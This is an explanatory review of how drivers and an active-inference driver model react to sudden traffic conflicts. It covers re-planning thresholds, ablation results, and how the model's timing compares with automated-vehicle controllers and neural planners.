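Johnson and colleagues ran the experiment for this conflict in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. The 64 participants, aged 22 to 82, drove along a suburban two-lane road at 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second). After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving, an oncoming car left its lane on a curved path that would end in a head-on collision 5.15 seconds later. Each participant met only one such car, so nobody could learn to expect it.

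The car followed one of three paths, which differed in where it would be at the moment of contact.

| Path | Position of the oncoming car at contact | Drivers | Avoided a crash | How they did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Far side of the driver's lane, near the shoulder | 21 | 19 | Passed on the side nearer the road's centre |
| Medium | Middle of the driver's lane | 22 | 3 | Passed on the side nearer the road's centre |
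| Shallow | Near the centre line | 21 | 20 | Passed on the shoulder side |

All three paths gave drivers the same time until contact, yet 86 per cent of drivers crashed on the medium path. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. On the steep path, it eventually becomes clear that the oncoming car will cross the lane, and a gap opens behind it. On the medium path, the car heads straight at the driver and may continue or return to its own lane, so neither side is clearly safe.

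They illustrate the argument by calculating, for successive moments, every position each car could reach within the next 4 seconds. The positions that only the driver's car could reach form an area where the driver is safe whatever the oncoming car does. In the steep example, this area disappears after about a second and returns once the oncoming car can no longer get back to its lane. In the medium example it never returns, and on the shallow path it tends to return 1 to 1.5 seconds sooner than on the others.

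Johnson and colleagues assume the driver believes the oncoming car might steer back towards its own lane but will not steer further towards the shoulder. Without that restriction, the safe area on the shallow path would typically open much later.

Only three drivers escaped on the medium path. All three steered towards the centre without braking, and two then ran over the edge of the road while correcting. If the oncoming car had turned back, their manoeuvre would probably have caused a crash, and several of the drivers who crashed would have been safe. Johnson and colleagues therefore warn against judging an evasive manoeuvre by its result.

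The three paths also differ in how far the driver has to move, which could explain some of the crashes more simply. Schumann and colleagues matched the study's dimensions, with a lane 3.65 metres wide and cars 1.72 metres wide. A driver in the middle of the lane has to move aside by roughly 0.3 metres to miss the car on the steep path, 0.1 metres on the shallow path and 1.7 metres on the medium one. At a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the limit used to calculate safe areas, these moves take about 0.3, 0.2 and 0.75 seconds respectively. Three drivers facing the shallow path were already far enough over that they hardly had to steer.

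But distance alone does not explain how drivers behaved on the medium path. About half of them steered towards the shoulder at some point, and about 85 per cent towards the centre. Many steered towards the shoulder first and then towards the centre, as if they had expected the car to return to its lane. Hardly anyone did this on the steep path. The experiment cannot show how many of the crashes came from this hesitation and how many from the longer distance, because both changed together.

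### Why the reactions took about four seconds

Johnson and colleagues put typical reaction times at 3.5 to 4 seconds, and Schumann and colleagues, who treat braking and steering separately, at about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. These values are far longer than the 1.5 seconds Green gives for reactions to a surprise. They are measured from the moment the oncoming car begins its curve, and at first the car hardly moves sideways. In a similar scenario that Li and colleagues published in 2019, the oncoming car jumped from standstill to full speed. Participants took 1.41 seconds on average to steer in the direction the car was moving and 3.38 seconds to steer the other way.

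A driver in Leeds who reacted after 4 seconds had little more than a second left, which is enough time to move aside by 0.3 metres. On the medium path, a driver who began to steer after 4.4 seconds could not have moved 1.7 metres in time, even at the acceleration limit of 6 metres per second squared.

Most drivers released the accelerator, usually as their first reaction, before they braked or steered. The time to the first reaction did not differ between the three paths, but the time to braking or steering did. It was longest on the steep path and shortest on the shallow one, mainly because of steering. Johnson and colleagues regard releasing the accelerator as a preparatory reflex that comes before the driver has fully assessed the situation.

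The re-planning model cannot reproduce this reflex, because the simulated driver cannot lift its foot off the accelerator as a precaution before a full re-plan. Schumann and colleagues compared only the model's braking and steering with the human data. The early release suggests that drivers begin to depart from the old plan before they replace it.

### What the model does on the three paths

The model assumes that the other car does not react to the driver, which causes no problem here because the car in the simulator also followed a fixed path. Schumann and colleagues mirrored the three paths for right-hand traffic and simulated each 64 times. Like the participants, the simulated driver usually passed on the side nearer the road's centre on the steep path and on the shoulder side on the shallow path. It crashed in about 82 per cent of runs on the medium path and 6 per cent on the shallow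 one.

The model's crash rate of 82 per cent is close to the 86 per cent of human drivers. However, the human rate comes from 19 crashes among 22 drivers, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 65 to 97 per cent. A model that crashed in 70 per cent of runs would also be consistent with these data. The model's steering is stronger evidence than the similar crash rates, because the model reverses its direction of steering between the steep and shallow paths and mostly crashes on the path between them.

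In one run on the medium path, the simulated driver makes a full re-plan 1.8 seconds before the crash, and three more follow at intervals of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The first new plan is to brake sharply and steer slightly towards the shoulder. Schumann and colleagues attribute the steering to the rule that makes the model predict that other cars will return to their lanes. The plan does little to reduce the predicted collision, so the surprise remains high and the total soon reaches the threshold again. The next two plans continue to brake, which lowers the impact speed. By the fourth re-plan, no available plan avoids the crash.

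On the steep path, the driver also finds no clear way out at the first re-plan. The predicted positions of the oncoming car are spread so widely that hardly any plan is better than the current one, and the driver makes only small corrections. By the next re-plan, about half a second later, the oncoming car is closer and the predictions have narrowed, and the driver finds the gap on the side nearer the centre. The delay was useful in this run because the gap did not exist at the first re-plan.

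This sequence resembles the participants' changes of direction, which a model that reacts once with a fixed manoeuvre could not reproduce. But the comparison covers only the outcomes and the times of the first braking and steering. Nobody has checked whether the model changes direction as often as drivers do, or at the same moments, although Johnson and colleagues recorded the sequence of each driver's actions.

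The model matches participants' reaction times less well than their crashes. Its overall range and medians are close to theirs, but participants' steering times were shorter on the shallow path than on the steep one, and the model's are not. On the shallow path, the model typically steers at least half a second later than people do. Schumann and colleagues note that many participants on the steep path avoided the crash mainly by braking and steered only slightly at the end, which lengthened their steering times, while the model relies more on steering. They suggest that individual preferences for braking or swerving may explain the difference but leave the question open.

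That explanation fits the steep path better than the shallow one, where about 80 per cent of participants steered towards the shoulder and about 20 per cent braked. A small correction was enough there, and people made it early. In the model, however, even a correction of a few centimetres has to wait for a full re-plan. A driver who can adjust the current plan slightly while still undecided about a larger manoeuvre would steer sooner. No one has tested this explanation.

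People presumably need some time to notice that an oncoming car is drifting, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't include limits on how well drivers perceive such movement. Since they tuned the accumulation rate partly on this conflict, a lower rate may be compensating for the missing delay. The model can then get the total reaction time right but divide it wrongly between noticing the danger and giving up the plan.

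### A car that turns right without yielding

The junction data come from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, *Driver Response to Right Turning Path Intrusions at Signalized Intersections* (Ziraldo, Attalla and colleagues, 2020). In the study, a car turned right into the lane of a driver who had the green light. Canadian rules allow a right turn on red, but the turning car must yield. This car did not, and drivers could avoid it by braking or by moving into a free lane on their left.

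The conflict had two variants. In the first, the other car waited at the stop line and pulled out when the driver was about 4 seconds away. In the second, it approached at constant speed without stopping, timed to cross the stop line when the driver was about 1.5 seconds from the junction. Drivers reacted sooner in the second variant. About half of them swerved in each variant. Those who swerved reacted later on average than the others but did not crash significantly more often.

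According to the abstract of the Guelph study, 107 drivers each met both variants. Schumann and colleagues describe 52 participants who each met three of the conflicts. They used only each person's first conflict, 26 for each variant, because reaction times and crash rates changed with repetition, a sign that people had begun to expect the other car. This makes the data suitable for a model of surprise but leaves a small sample.

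Ziraldo and colleagues measured reaction time from the moment the turning car crossed the stop line. For the moving car this is late, since an attentive driver can see before then that it is not slowing down. In a companion study of cars from the left, *Driver Response to Left Incurring Path Intrusions at Sign-Controlled Intersections*, Ziraldo, Attalla and colleagues (2020) report that many participants anticipated a moving car before measurement began, and they propose starting it when the car is further from the junction. The late start may therefore explain some of the apparent speed of reactions to the moving car. The comparison with the model is still fair as long as reaction times for both the model and the drivers are measured from the same point.

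Schumann and colleagues ran each variant 96 times, with initial speeds that varied within the limits of the experiment. In a run with the waiting car, the simulated driver at first expects it to yield, even after it begins to move. The total reaches the threshold 2.8 seconds after the car pulls out, and the driver brakes and steers slightly left. Because the car has already broken the rules, its next movements are hard to predict, and the new plan lowers the predicted risk only a little. The driver re-plans again one second later and gets past.

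In a run with the moving car, evidence begins to build when the car fails to slow down for the stop line. The driver re-plans 1.8 seconds before contact and chooses to brake and steer a little, but it is too late to stop and the steering is too weak. Another re-plan 0.8 seconds later does not help, and the cars collide. A sharper swerve at the first re-plan would have avoided the crash, but the driver could not tell then whether it would be worthwhile. In some runs, the random search finds a sharp swerve anyway, and the driver avoids the crash.

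The model avoids most crashes with the waiting car and often crashes with the moving one, as the participants did. It reacts sooner to the moving car, and its median reaction times are generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. With so few drivers, a closer match would be hard to establish. If individual reaction times have a standard deviation of half a second, the standard error of the median is about 0.12 seconds for all 26 drivers and about 0.17 seconds for the 13 or so who swerved.

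The steering times have another source of uncertainty. The experiment recorded the steering wheel angle, but the model uses the road wheel angle, and Ziraldo and colleagues did not report the ratio between them. Schumann and colleagues used the ratio from the Leeds simulator, where 5 degrees at the steering wheel correspond to about 0.44 degrees at the road wheels.

With the moving car, the model crashes slightly less often than people do. About a tenth of the participants (two or three people) crashed into the car without any noticeable reaction, and Schumann and colleagues suggest they may have been distracted. The simulated driver watches the other car at every step and always reacts once enough evidence has accumulated, so the model can only describe attentive drivers.

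### Fitted results and a prediction

The paper lists 26 essential parameters. Schumann and colleagues took 12 from the literature, mostly from the 2024 model of routine driving, and set one, the slight deceleration when no pedal is pressed, by logical reasoning. They tuned the other 13, usually trying only three or four values for each but more for the accumulation rate.

The model has 13 adjustable values, so a good match in the two conflicts used for tuning is weak evidence by itself, even though the fit depends mostly on two of those values. In the oncoming-car and junction conflicts, a slightly higher accumulation rate would make reaction times more accurate but outcomes less accurate, and a lower rate would do the reverse. The published rate is a compromise, and although the trade-off is slight, the lack of a single rate that matches both reaction times and outcomes suggests that something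 in the model's structure is wrong or missing.

The junction is the only real test of prediction, because none of the 13 values changed. The country, simulator and manoeuvre were all new, and the model's reaction times matched the drivers' to within the precision of the data. Tuning is a less plausible explanation for this match than for those in the other conflicts.

Schumann and colleagues still had to program the rule that a turning car yields, which the other conflicts did not need, and the driver's trust in that rule delays the reaction. They also knew the set-up of the experiment when they built the simulation. A stricter test would fix every rule in advance and predict results that nobody has yet collected, such as the minimum reaction time at short gaps and whether drivers brake or swerve at different speeds.

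The model could also be tested on road data. *Driver response times to turn-in-path events from real world responses in SHRP-2* (2026) covers 259 crashes and near-crashes in which another vehicle turned into the path of a driver going straight, and measures reaction time from two starting points. Comparing the model with these events would show whether it also fits drivers outside a simulator, where a crash has real consequences. The near-crashes were selected by hard braking, which would complicate the comparison, as it does for rear-end conflicts.

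In both the Leeds and the Guelph conflicts, the model's reaction times vary less than the drivers' do. Schumann and colleagues think this is mainly because every simulated driver has the same parameters. Giving each one a different accumulation rate would widen the spread, but so would noise in the accumulation, and it is impossible to distinguish the two effects with only one reaction per participant.

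Few other models have been tested as broadly. Schumann and colleagues tested one, ADAPT, on the oncoming-car conflict. ADAPT is a machine-learned model that predicts the paths of road users, and it reproduced human behaviour poorly, probably because such conflicts are rare in its training data. They did not test a model that accumulates looming, or a simpler surprise model, on the three conflicts. Their results therefore show that re-planning at a threshold can reproduce the main patterns, but not that a simpler model would fail to reproduce the timing of responses alone.

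The follow-up on emotion does not add to this evidence because it compares neither its simulated emotions nor its reaction times with human data. Schumann and colleagues reuse the same re-planning rule to derive signals of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how alert the driver is). They simulate 128 runs each of a scenario with an oncoming car on the steep path and one with a car that ignores a give-way sign, though the other car obeys the rules in half of the runs. In the study's example of the steep path, the simulated driver first re-plans 2.6 seconds after the oncoming car starts to cross, about a second earlier than the drivers in Leeds typically braked or steered.

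## Simulations with the threshold and other parts removed

A model with many parts can match human data for reasons that have little to do with its re-planning threshold. To see what each part contributes, Schumann and colleagues removed seven parts one at a time and simulated the three conflicts again. This kind of test, called an ablation, shows what a part does inside one model. If reactions become much too fast without the threshold, the model depends on it or on something else that does the same job. That wouldn't show that the brain has a threshold, since a model with slower perception or a slower planner might produce the same reaction times.

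The result also depends on the settings of the remaining parts. Schumann and colleagues tuned those settings with every part in place and do not report retuning them after removing a part. A variant may therefore fit badly partly because its settings were tuned for the full model.

### The seven variants and their scores

| Part removed | What the simulated driver does instead |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Makes a full re-plan at every 0.2-second step |
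| Prediction noise | Predicts the other car's path without random changes in its acceleration and steering |
| Pedal limits | Switches between accelerator and brake without delay |
| Looming perception | Perceives distance and speed directly |
| Looming limit only | Perceives looming however weak it is |
| Bias towards rule-following | Predicts the other car from mechanics alone |
| Epistemic value | Chooses plans by pragmatic value alone |

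Three measures compare each variant with human drivers. For the braking car, the mean absolute error is the average distance between the human regression line and a straight line fitted to the simulated results. It is measured in seconds for reaction time and metres per second squared for braking.

For the other two conflicts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each outcome occurred. With P as the human shares, Q as the simulated shares and M as the average of the two, it is

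JS = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 0.69 when they have no outcome in common. On the medium path of the oncoming car, 86 per cent of drivers crashed. If we count only crashes and escapes, a model that crashes in 82 per cent of runs scores 0.002, one that crashes in 52 per cent scores 0.07, and one that never crashes scores 0.48. A variant that crashes less often than the full model can therefore get a worse score.

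The Wasserstein distance, also in seconds, is the average amount by which the simulated reaction times would have to shift to match the distribution of the human ones. If two drivers react after 1 and 3 seconds and two simulated drivers both react after 2, the averages agree but the distance is 1 second, so a model also scores worse if its reaction times vary too little.

Schumann and colleagues count a difference between two variants as meaningful if it is more than three times its estimated standard deviation. That is a strict cutoff for groups of 21 to 26 drivers, and real differences between variants can fall below it.

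### Re-planning at every step

Without accumulation, the simulated driver responds as soon as it detects a change in the other car's behaviour, and reaction times fell drastically in all three conflicts. In the run behind a braking car where the reaction time was 1.4 seconds, accumulation took 0.6 seconds, so removing it would leave about 0.8. Drivers in the braking experiments averaged 0.95 seconds at the same time gap, and most of them expected the car ahead to brake.

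At the junction, the full model, like the participants, often crashed into the car that turned without stopping. The variant braked and steered early enough to avoid all of these crashes. This result is stronger evidence than the others because Schumann and colleagues had not tuned any settings on the junction data.

Reacting early caused the variant to crash in most runs on the shallow path, where the oncoming car only partly enters the driver's lane. In the simulator study by Johnson and colleagues, 20 of the 21 participants avoided a crash on this path by moving slightly towards the shoulder.

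The problem starts when the driver first re-plans, while the oncoming car is still far away. The oncoming car might cross the lane, stay near the centre line or turn back, and the predictions include all three possibilities. Steering to either side leads into some of the predicted positions, so the search selects braking. One step later the predictions are almost as wide, and braking is again the best plan. After a few seconds the driver's car has stopped. By the time the predictions are narrow enough to show which side is free, the driver can't steer there, because a car can move sideways only while it is rolling.

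Stopping would still have been a good plan if the oncoming car had then passed in front. The supplement to the preprint by Schumann and colleagues gives the three paths, which allow a rough calculation. Both cars travel at 17.9 metres per second, and without braking they would make contact 5.15 seconds after the oncoming car begins its curve. If the driver starts to brake at 5 metres per second squared 2 seconds into the curve, the driver's car stops 3.6 seconds later. The oncoming car then reaches it about 6.5 seconds into the curve, 1.4 seconds later than without braking, and keeps moving sideways during that extra time.

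| Path | Overlap of the two cars if the driver keeps going | Overlap if the driver has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.3 m | None, 2.8 m to spare |
| Medium | 1.7 m | None, 0.3 m to spare |
| Shallow | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |

The calculation ignores the angle of the oncoming car, so the margin on the medium path is uncertain. But it shows why the crashes were concentrated on the shallow path. A driver who kept going would have had to move aside by about 10 centimetres, but if the driver stops, the oncoming car has time to drift further into the lane, and the cars overlap by nearly half their width. Pulling away would not help either, because the model limits pedal changes and how fast acceleration can build up, so the car would move only about 0.3 metres in the 0.9 seconds between stopping and contact.

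In the full model, accumulation delays the re-plan until the predictions have narrowed. The planner also contributes to the crash because it compares plans without considering that the driver will see more in the next second and can change course then. Sophisticated inference, a more demanding version of active inference, includes what the agent expects to learn later, but Schumann and colleagues left it out for simplicity. With it, the planner could account for the advantage of slowing a little while keeping enough speed to steer. It might then react early on the shallow path without stopping, so re-planning at every step need not lead to the crash.

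The ablation also compares accumulation with just one alternative, no delay at all. It doesn't test a fixed delay between recognising the danger and re-planning, or a momentary trigger that fires when surprise exceeds a set value, either of which would also slow the reactions.

We can estimate when a momentary trigger would fire. In the run behind a braking car, surprise is about 252,000 when the driver recognises the danger and 294,000 three steps later, when accumulated surprise passes the threshold. A trigger set at 290,000 would produce the same reaction. But in a collision at 10 metres per second, surprise can't exceed 300,000, and it would reach 290,000 only 0.2 seconds before contact. A trigger low enough for that conflict, such as 150,000, would fire in both conflicts as soon as the driver is certain of a collision. So when the driver recognises a danger suddenly, accumulation can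 produce a sensible delay in both conflicts, but a single trigger can't. When certainty grows slowly, as with the oncoming car, a trigger might do nearly as well.

### Other parts that change reaction times

The threshold is one of several parts that determine when the simulated driver reacts. The table shows how reaction times changed after each removal.

| Part removed | Braking car | Oncoming car | Turning car |
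|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Much shorter | Much shorter | Much shorter |
| Prediction noise | Slightly longer | Much shorter | Much shorter |
| Pedal limits | About 0.2 s shorter for braking | About 0.2 s shorter for braking | About 0.2 s shorter for braking |
| Looming perception, or only its limit | Shorter at long time gaps | Little change | Little change |
| Bias towards rule-following | Marginally longer | Slightly longer | Shorter |
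| Epistemic value | Changed | No significant change | No significant change |

Prediction noise speeds up the driver's reaction behind a braking car, because the driver considers that the car may brake even harder, which adds surprise. With an oncoming or turning car, noise spreads out the predictions and makes it harder to find a way past. Without noise, the driver found a way past sooner and avoided every collision in both of these conflicts.

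The variant without noise nearly always steered towards the centre of the road, whichever of its three paths the oncoming car took. Participants did so on the steep path but steered towards the shoulder on the shallow one. The variant avoided a collision only because the oncoming car happened to continue as predicted. Schumann and colleagues point out that the same early swerve could cause a collision if the car turned back into its own lane. Uncertainty therefore explains a large part of the long reaction times in this conflict, in addition to accumulation.

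The looming limit, below which the simulated driver can't see that a car is getting closer, matters when the driver is behind a braking car. Removing only the limit gave almost the same results as removing looming perception altogether. The limit therefore accounts for most of looming perception's effect on braking times, and the way perception errors grow with distance has little effect.

The looming limit may also account for much of the relation between reaction time and time gap. At 20 metres per second, with the car ahead braking at 5 metres per second squared, looming passes the limit about 0.65 seconds later at a time gap of 3 seconds than at a gap of 1.5 seconds. That adds roughly 0.4 seconds of reaction time per second of time gap, close to the slope of 0.445 in the regression line from the braking experiments. At short gaps, looming passes the limit within a step or two, which fits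 the model's nearly constant reaction time of about 1 second there. On this estimate, accumulation mostly slows reactions at every gap, and the limit makes them depend on the gap.

This is a difficulty for the model, because adding a minimum looming value did not improve the fit in the looming task of Markkula and colleagues. Researchers need to test this minimum separately, with drivers watching a whole road, before they can attribute the slope to it.

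Without the pedal limits, the driver brakes about 0.2 seconds sooner, which is the time the foot takes to change pedals in the model. The full model already brakes slightly too early and steers slightly too late in the oncoming-car conflict. Changing the accumulation rate can't correct both errors, because it shifts braking and steering together.

### The bias towards rule-following

Without this bias, the simulated driver judges how likely the other car is to break the rules from mechanics alone. At the junction, it gave weight to the possible collision earlier, reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash. The participants and the simulated driver in the full model reacted later because they expected the other driver to yield. So part of the delay at the junction comes from this expectation, which acts before much evidence against the plan has built up.

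The bias matters most when there is no hazard. In the supplement to the preprint, Schumann and colleagues describe a test in which an oncoming car stays in its lane. Both cars travel at 15 metres per second and start 150 metres apart. With the bias, the driver kept to its course in 19 of 20 runs. In all 20 runs without it, the driver moved towards the shoulder, braked, or did both, which on an ordinary two-lane road would mean reacting this way to every oncoming car. Removing the prediction noise would also have stopped this behaviour, but the model needs the noise to produce realistic crashes, so the noise is part of the reason it needs the bias.

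The reported effect of removing the bias when the oncoming car takes the medium path changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Schumann and colleagues found that the driver without the bias avoided every collision on this path, which they attributed to it taking dangerous paths seriously sooner. In the published version, removing the bias only makes crashes on the medium path less frequent, while crashes on the shallow path become more frequent and reactions become slightly slower. Their new explanation is that the driver without the bias often predicts that the oncoming car will leave the road before reaching it, so surprise builds up more slowly.

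Between the two versions, the bias moved from the scoring of predictions into the predictions themselves, and other settings changed too. Removing the bias gave different results in these two reasonable implementations of the same idea, which shows how much an ablation result can depend on the implementation.

### Searching more plans

The simulated driver also crashes because it searches only a limited number of plans. When Schumann and colleagues raised the number of candidate plans from 100 to 1,000 per round in the oncoming-car conflict, collisions fell from 82.3 to 51.6 per cent of runs on the medium path and from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent on the shallow path.

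If each figure comes from 64 runs, as in the main simulations, the difference on the medium path is almost four times its standard error. On the shallow path, the difference is about four crashes versus two, which could easily be due to chance.

A better search makes the model behave less like the participants, 86 per cent of whom crashed on the medium path. This supports the idea that people under time pressure consider few options. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not vary how much time or attention drivers had for planning. More than half of the runs with the larger search still ended in a crash. Schumann and colleagues attribute these crashes to uncertain predictions and to the expectation that the oncoming car will return to its lane.

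The sensitivity analysis seems to give a different result. Changing the number of candidate plans had a weak effect on the fit, and Schumann and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in outcomes. But in the simplified calculation above, a fall from 82 to 52 per cent changes the Jensen-Shannon divergence only from about 0.002 to 0.07, and with 22 drivers on the medium path the divergence is uncertain. The scores can therefore fail to show a change in behaviour that is obvious from the crash counts.

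### Changing the accumulation rate

For the sensitivity analysis, Schumann and colleagues changed the 13 tuned settings one at a time, most by roughly a factor of ten, and simulated all three conflicts again. The accumulation rate λ mattered most, and moderate changes to it could worsen the fit of reaction times by seconds.

A high enough λ makes the driver re-plan at every step, so the threshold has no effect. The λ required depends on the conflict, because one step of evidence reaches the threshold of 1 only if λ is at least 1 divided by the surprise.

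| Situation | Surprise per step | λ needed to re-plan at every step, relative to the published value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain head-on collision in 2 s, both cars at 17.9 m/s | 612,000 | 1.5 times |
| Certain collision in 2 s at an impact speed of 10 m/s | 200,000 | 4.5 times |
| Driving 5 m/s below the preferred speed | 1,500 | About 600 times |

With λ at ten times the published value, a driver would re-plan continually when a collision looked certain, but only about every 12 seconds behind a slow tractor. The variant without accumulation is the extreme case of this range.

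Smaller changes make the model's timing more accurate but its outcomes less accurate. One likely reason is that the model steers at least half a second too late on the shallow path, so re-planning earlier brings its timing closer to people's but also helps it escape at the junction, where many people crashed. If so, drivers react sooner than the model but less effectively, perhaps because their first manoeuvre is weaker, though the simulations do not test this.

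Raising or lowering the noise used to update the driver's belief also tended to worsen the fit, although some of the differences were not significant. The model generally fitted best when the noise used to predict the other car was at its published value. The time over which the model checks whether the other car will follow the rules affected only the reaction times behind a braking car and the outcomes at the junction.

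Changing one setting at a time can't reveal settings that compensate for each other. The time to a re-plan in a predicted collision depends on λ multiplied by the collision cost, so the fit may be far less sensitive to offsetting changes in both than to a change in one alone. The analysis shows that changing a single setting can easily disrupt the model, but not that the published values are the only ones that would work.

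### What active inference adds

Of the seven removals, removing epistemic value had the smallest effect. It changed reaction times behind a braking car but made no significant difference to any other result. Epistemic value is the part of expected free energy that distinguishes active inference from ordinary cost-based planning.

This is unsurprising given the sizes of the terms in the model. Epistemic value measures how much an observation is expected to reveal about the other car. An observation can at most single out one of the 75 equally likely particles that make up the driver's belief, which gives an epistemic value of ln 75, or about 4.3, per step. The penalty for driving 1.5 metres per second below the preferred speed is 4.5 per step, and the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is 10,000, so epistemic value can hardly affect the choice between plans in an emergency.

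Schumann and colleagues concede that without epistemic value their model would be conceptually similar to belief-space model predictive control, an engineering method that plans ahead over a range of possible states and picks the plan that scores best on average. The simulated driver would then be such a controller with an added threshold for re-planning.

The resemblance goes further than the planning method, because preferences and costs are two ways of writing the same thing. An engineer can turn a cost c(o) into a preference distribution by making p(o) proportional to exp(−c(o)). A penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from a target speed, for example, becomes a normal distribution around that speed. The pragmatic value of a plan is then minus its average cost, apart from a constant, and the surprise that the driver accumulates is

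ε = average cost of the current plan − lowest possible cost

An engineer could build this accumulator without ever mentioning surprise.

Schumann and colleagues give two replies. First, they say they keep epistemic value in the full model because it matters in other kinds of traffic, especially where something blocks the driver's view, and their supplementary simulations show a substantial effect there. Second, they say real drivers can seek information in a conflict by honking, flashing their headlights or moving over a little to see how the other driver responds. The simulations leave this out because the other car never reacts.

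The theoretical reply is that engineers design controllers to perform well, whereas this model aims to reproduce human behavior, and that expected free energy, unlike the usual reward functions, gives it an objective derived from first principles. But those principles determine only the form of the objective, while the size of each penalty and λ come from hand-tuning. These three conflicts suggest that active inference offers a coherent way to describe the parts, but that the timing depends on the accumulator, the noise and the limits on perception and movement.

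The stronger case for the theory comes from ordinary driving. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents the model of routine driving that Schumann and colleagues built on. In one situation the simulated driver passes an object that blocks the view, and in another it divides its glances between the road and a second task. Uncertainty is the main problem in both, and a single objective governs both making progress and looking for information. A cost-based planner without a term for information would not slow down or look in order to learn something, though an engineer could add such a term.

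Schumann and colleagues say that the routine-driving model, which has no accumulator, would react too fast to a sudden hazard, much like their own variant without accumulation. They infer this from the variant, which, unlike the older model, has the pedal limits, the looming limit and the bias towards rule-following, all of which can delay a reaction. The older model might, however, recognise hard braking late, because its belief can't jump beyond its existing particles. It is plausible that a model with no accumulator and no such limits reacts too early, but the ablation doesn't measure how early.

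### A learned model without these parts

The learned model ADAPT, which Aydemir, Akan and Güney published in 2023, contains none of these mechanisms. It did poorly when Schumann and colleagues tested it on the oncoming-car conflict. They attribute this partly to the lack of such conflicts in its training data and partly to its simple learning objective.

The test covers one model and one conflict, so it provides little evidence about learned models in general, and newer ones trained on more crashes and near-crashes might do better. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model needs no computationally heavy search through candidate plans, handles complicated road layouts and predicts routine driving with increasing accuracy, but they object that it would describe behaviour without showing what produces it.

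They also suggest combining the accumulator with a learned model that predicts what the other car may do, which would replace or supplement the particles and their hand-written rules. Modelers would then not need to program the right of way separately for every junction. The accumulator would still be needed, because a prediction of the other car's path does not determine when the driver gives up the current plan.

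## Automated driving controllers that re-plan at every step

An automated vehicle does not have to decide when to abandon a plan if it computes a complete new one at every control step, whether or not anything has changed. The usual method is receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. Schumann and colleagues built their simulated driver on the same method, so the two designs differ mainly in when they search for a new plan.

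### One control step

Take a vehicle that plans 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. At every step, its controller goes through the same cycle:

1. Estimate where the vehicle and the road users around it are, and how fast they are moving.
2. Predict where a candidate sequence of 30 braking and steering commands would take the vehicle.
3. Search for the sequence with the lowest cost over the whole 3 seconds.
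4. Carry out the first command of that sequence.
5. Discard the other 29, move the horizon forward by 0.1 seconds and start again.

The cost expresses what the engineers want. For a driverless racing car, *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless (2026)* describes a controller that takes in the target path, the target speeds for the next few metres and the car's current state, and keeps the predicted path close to the target. A simple cost of this kind is

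J = Σ (q e_k² + r Δu_k²)

where e_k is the predicted error at step k, Δu_k is the change in the command from one step to the next, and the weights q and r set how much each matters. Controllers also obey hard limits. The one in *Learning based Predictive Error Estimation and Compensator Design* (2020) restricts both the steering angle and how far it may change in one step.

Discarding 29 of 30 commands and re-planning at every step lets the controller correct errors in its prediction. Suppose the plan is to brake at 3 metres per second squared, but the car slows at only 2.7 because the road slopes downhill. If the controller carried out all 30 commands without measuring again, the car would be 0.9 metres per second too fast after 3 seconds. With a new plan at every step, the error is only 0.03 metres per second at the next measurement, and the controller then plans to brake a little harder.

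### The delay behind a braking car

A controller that re-plans at every step still reacts with a delay, the sum of the times taken by sensing, computing and the brakes' response. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He, Chen and Shi, 2025) reports the computing time on a Level 4 vehicle, one that can drive itself under set conditions, running the open-source driving software Autoware. On average, 0.52 seconds passed between perception and decision, including 0.37 seconds spent moving data between programs. A faster way of sharing the data cut the total to 0.29 seconds.

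The vehicle's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, scans ten times a second, so a change in the car ahead waits 0.05 seconds on average for the next scan. Suppose the software needs two more scans to be sure that the car ahead is slowing, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The delay is then

0.05 + 0.2 + 0.52 + 0.2 = 0.97 seconds

or 0.74 seconds with the faster data sharing. The table compares the longer of these delays with the reaction times that the formula of Engström and colleagues gives for attentive drivers. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared until it stops. The braking columns show the constant deceleration, in metres per second squared, that would stop the following car 5 metres behind it.

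| Time gap | Driver's reaction time | Braking the driver needs | Controller's delay | Braking the controller needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 1.06 s | 6.9 | 0.97 s | 6.5 |
| 1.5 s | 1.60 s | 6.1 | 0.97 s | 4.4 |
| 3 s | 2.37 s | 4.2 | 0.97 s | 2.6 |

The controller goes through the same scans and the same computations at every gap, so its delay stays the same. The driver's reaction time depends on how fast the evidence grows, and looming grows slowly at a long gap. The vehicle's advantage is therefore only 0.09 seconds at the shortest gap but 1.4 seconds at the longest, where the driver needs the time least. (The 3-second gap lies beyond the conflicts behind the formula, so that figure is the least certain.)

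The controller's delay depends a little on how hard the tracked car brakes. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared slows by 1 metre per second over two scans, which a tracker can distinguish from measurement noise. A car braking at 1 metre per second squared takes one second to slow by the same amount.

### How long current systems take to plan

Many current planners are neural networks that turn camera images into a path without searching through candidate commands at each step. *GridDriver* (2026) reports 32.7 milliseconds for one planning pass on a desktop graphics card, easily fast enough for ten plans a second. The system also writes a sentence explaining each manoeuvre. This takes 153 milliseconds on average, so the writing is spread over later passes to avoid delaying the path.

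*Vault* (2026) reports 91 milliseconds for the whole chain from images to path, and *Latent-WAM* (2026) reports 107. Systems that include a language model take longer. *FeaXDrive* (2026) reports 349 milliseconds and *MindDrive* (2025) about 540, compared with roughly 750 and 1,100 for two earlier systems of the same type. Planners that write out their reasoning before choosing a path are slower still; *FactorDrive* (2026) reports a mean of 3.46 seconds.

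| System | Time for one plan | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| *Vault* | 91 ms | Image processing, 76 ms |
| *Latent-WAM* | 107 ms | Image processing, 100 ms |
| *FeaXDrive* | 349 ms | Vision-language model, 245 ms |
| *MindDrive* | 540 ms | Image processing, 400 ms |
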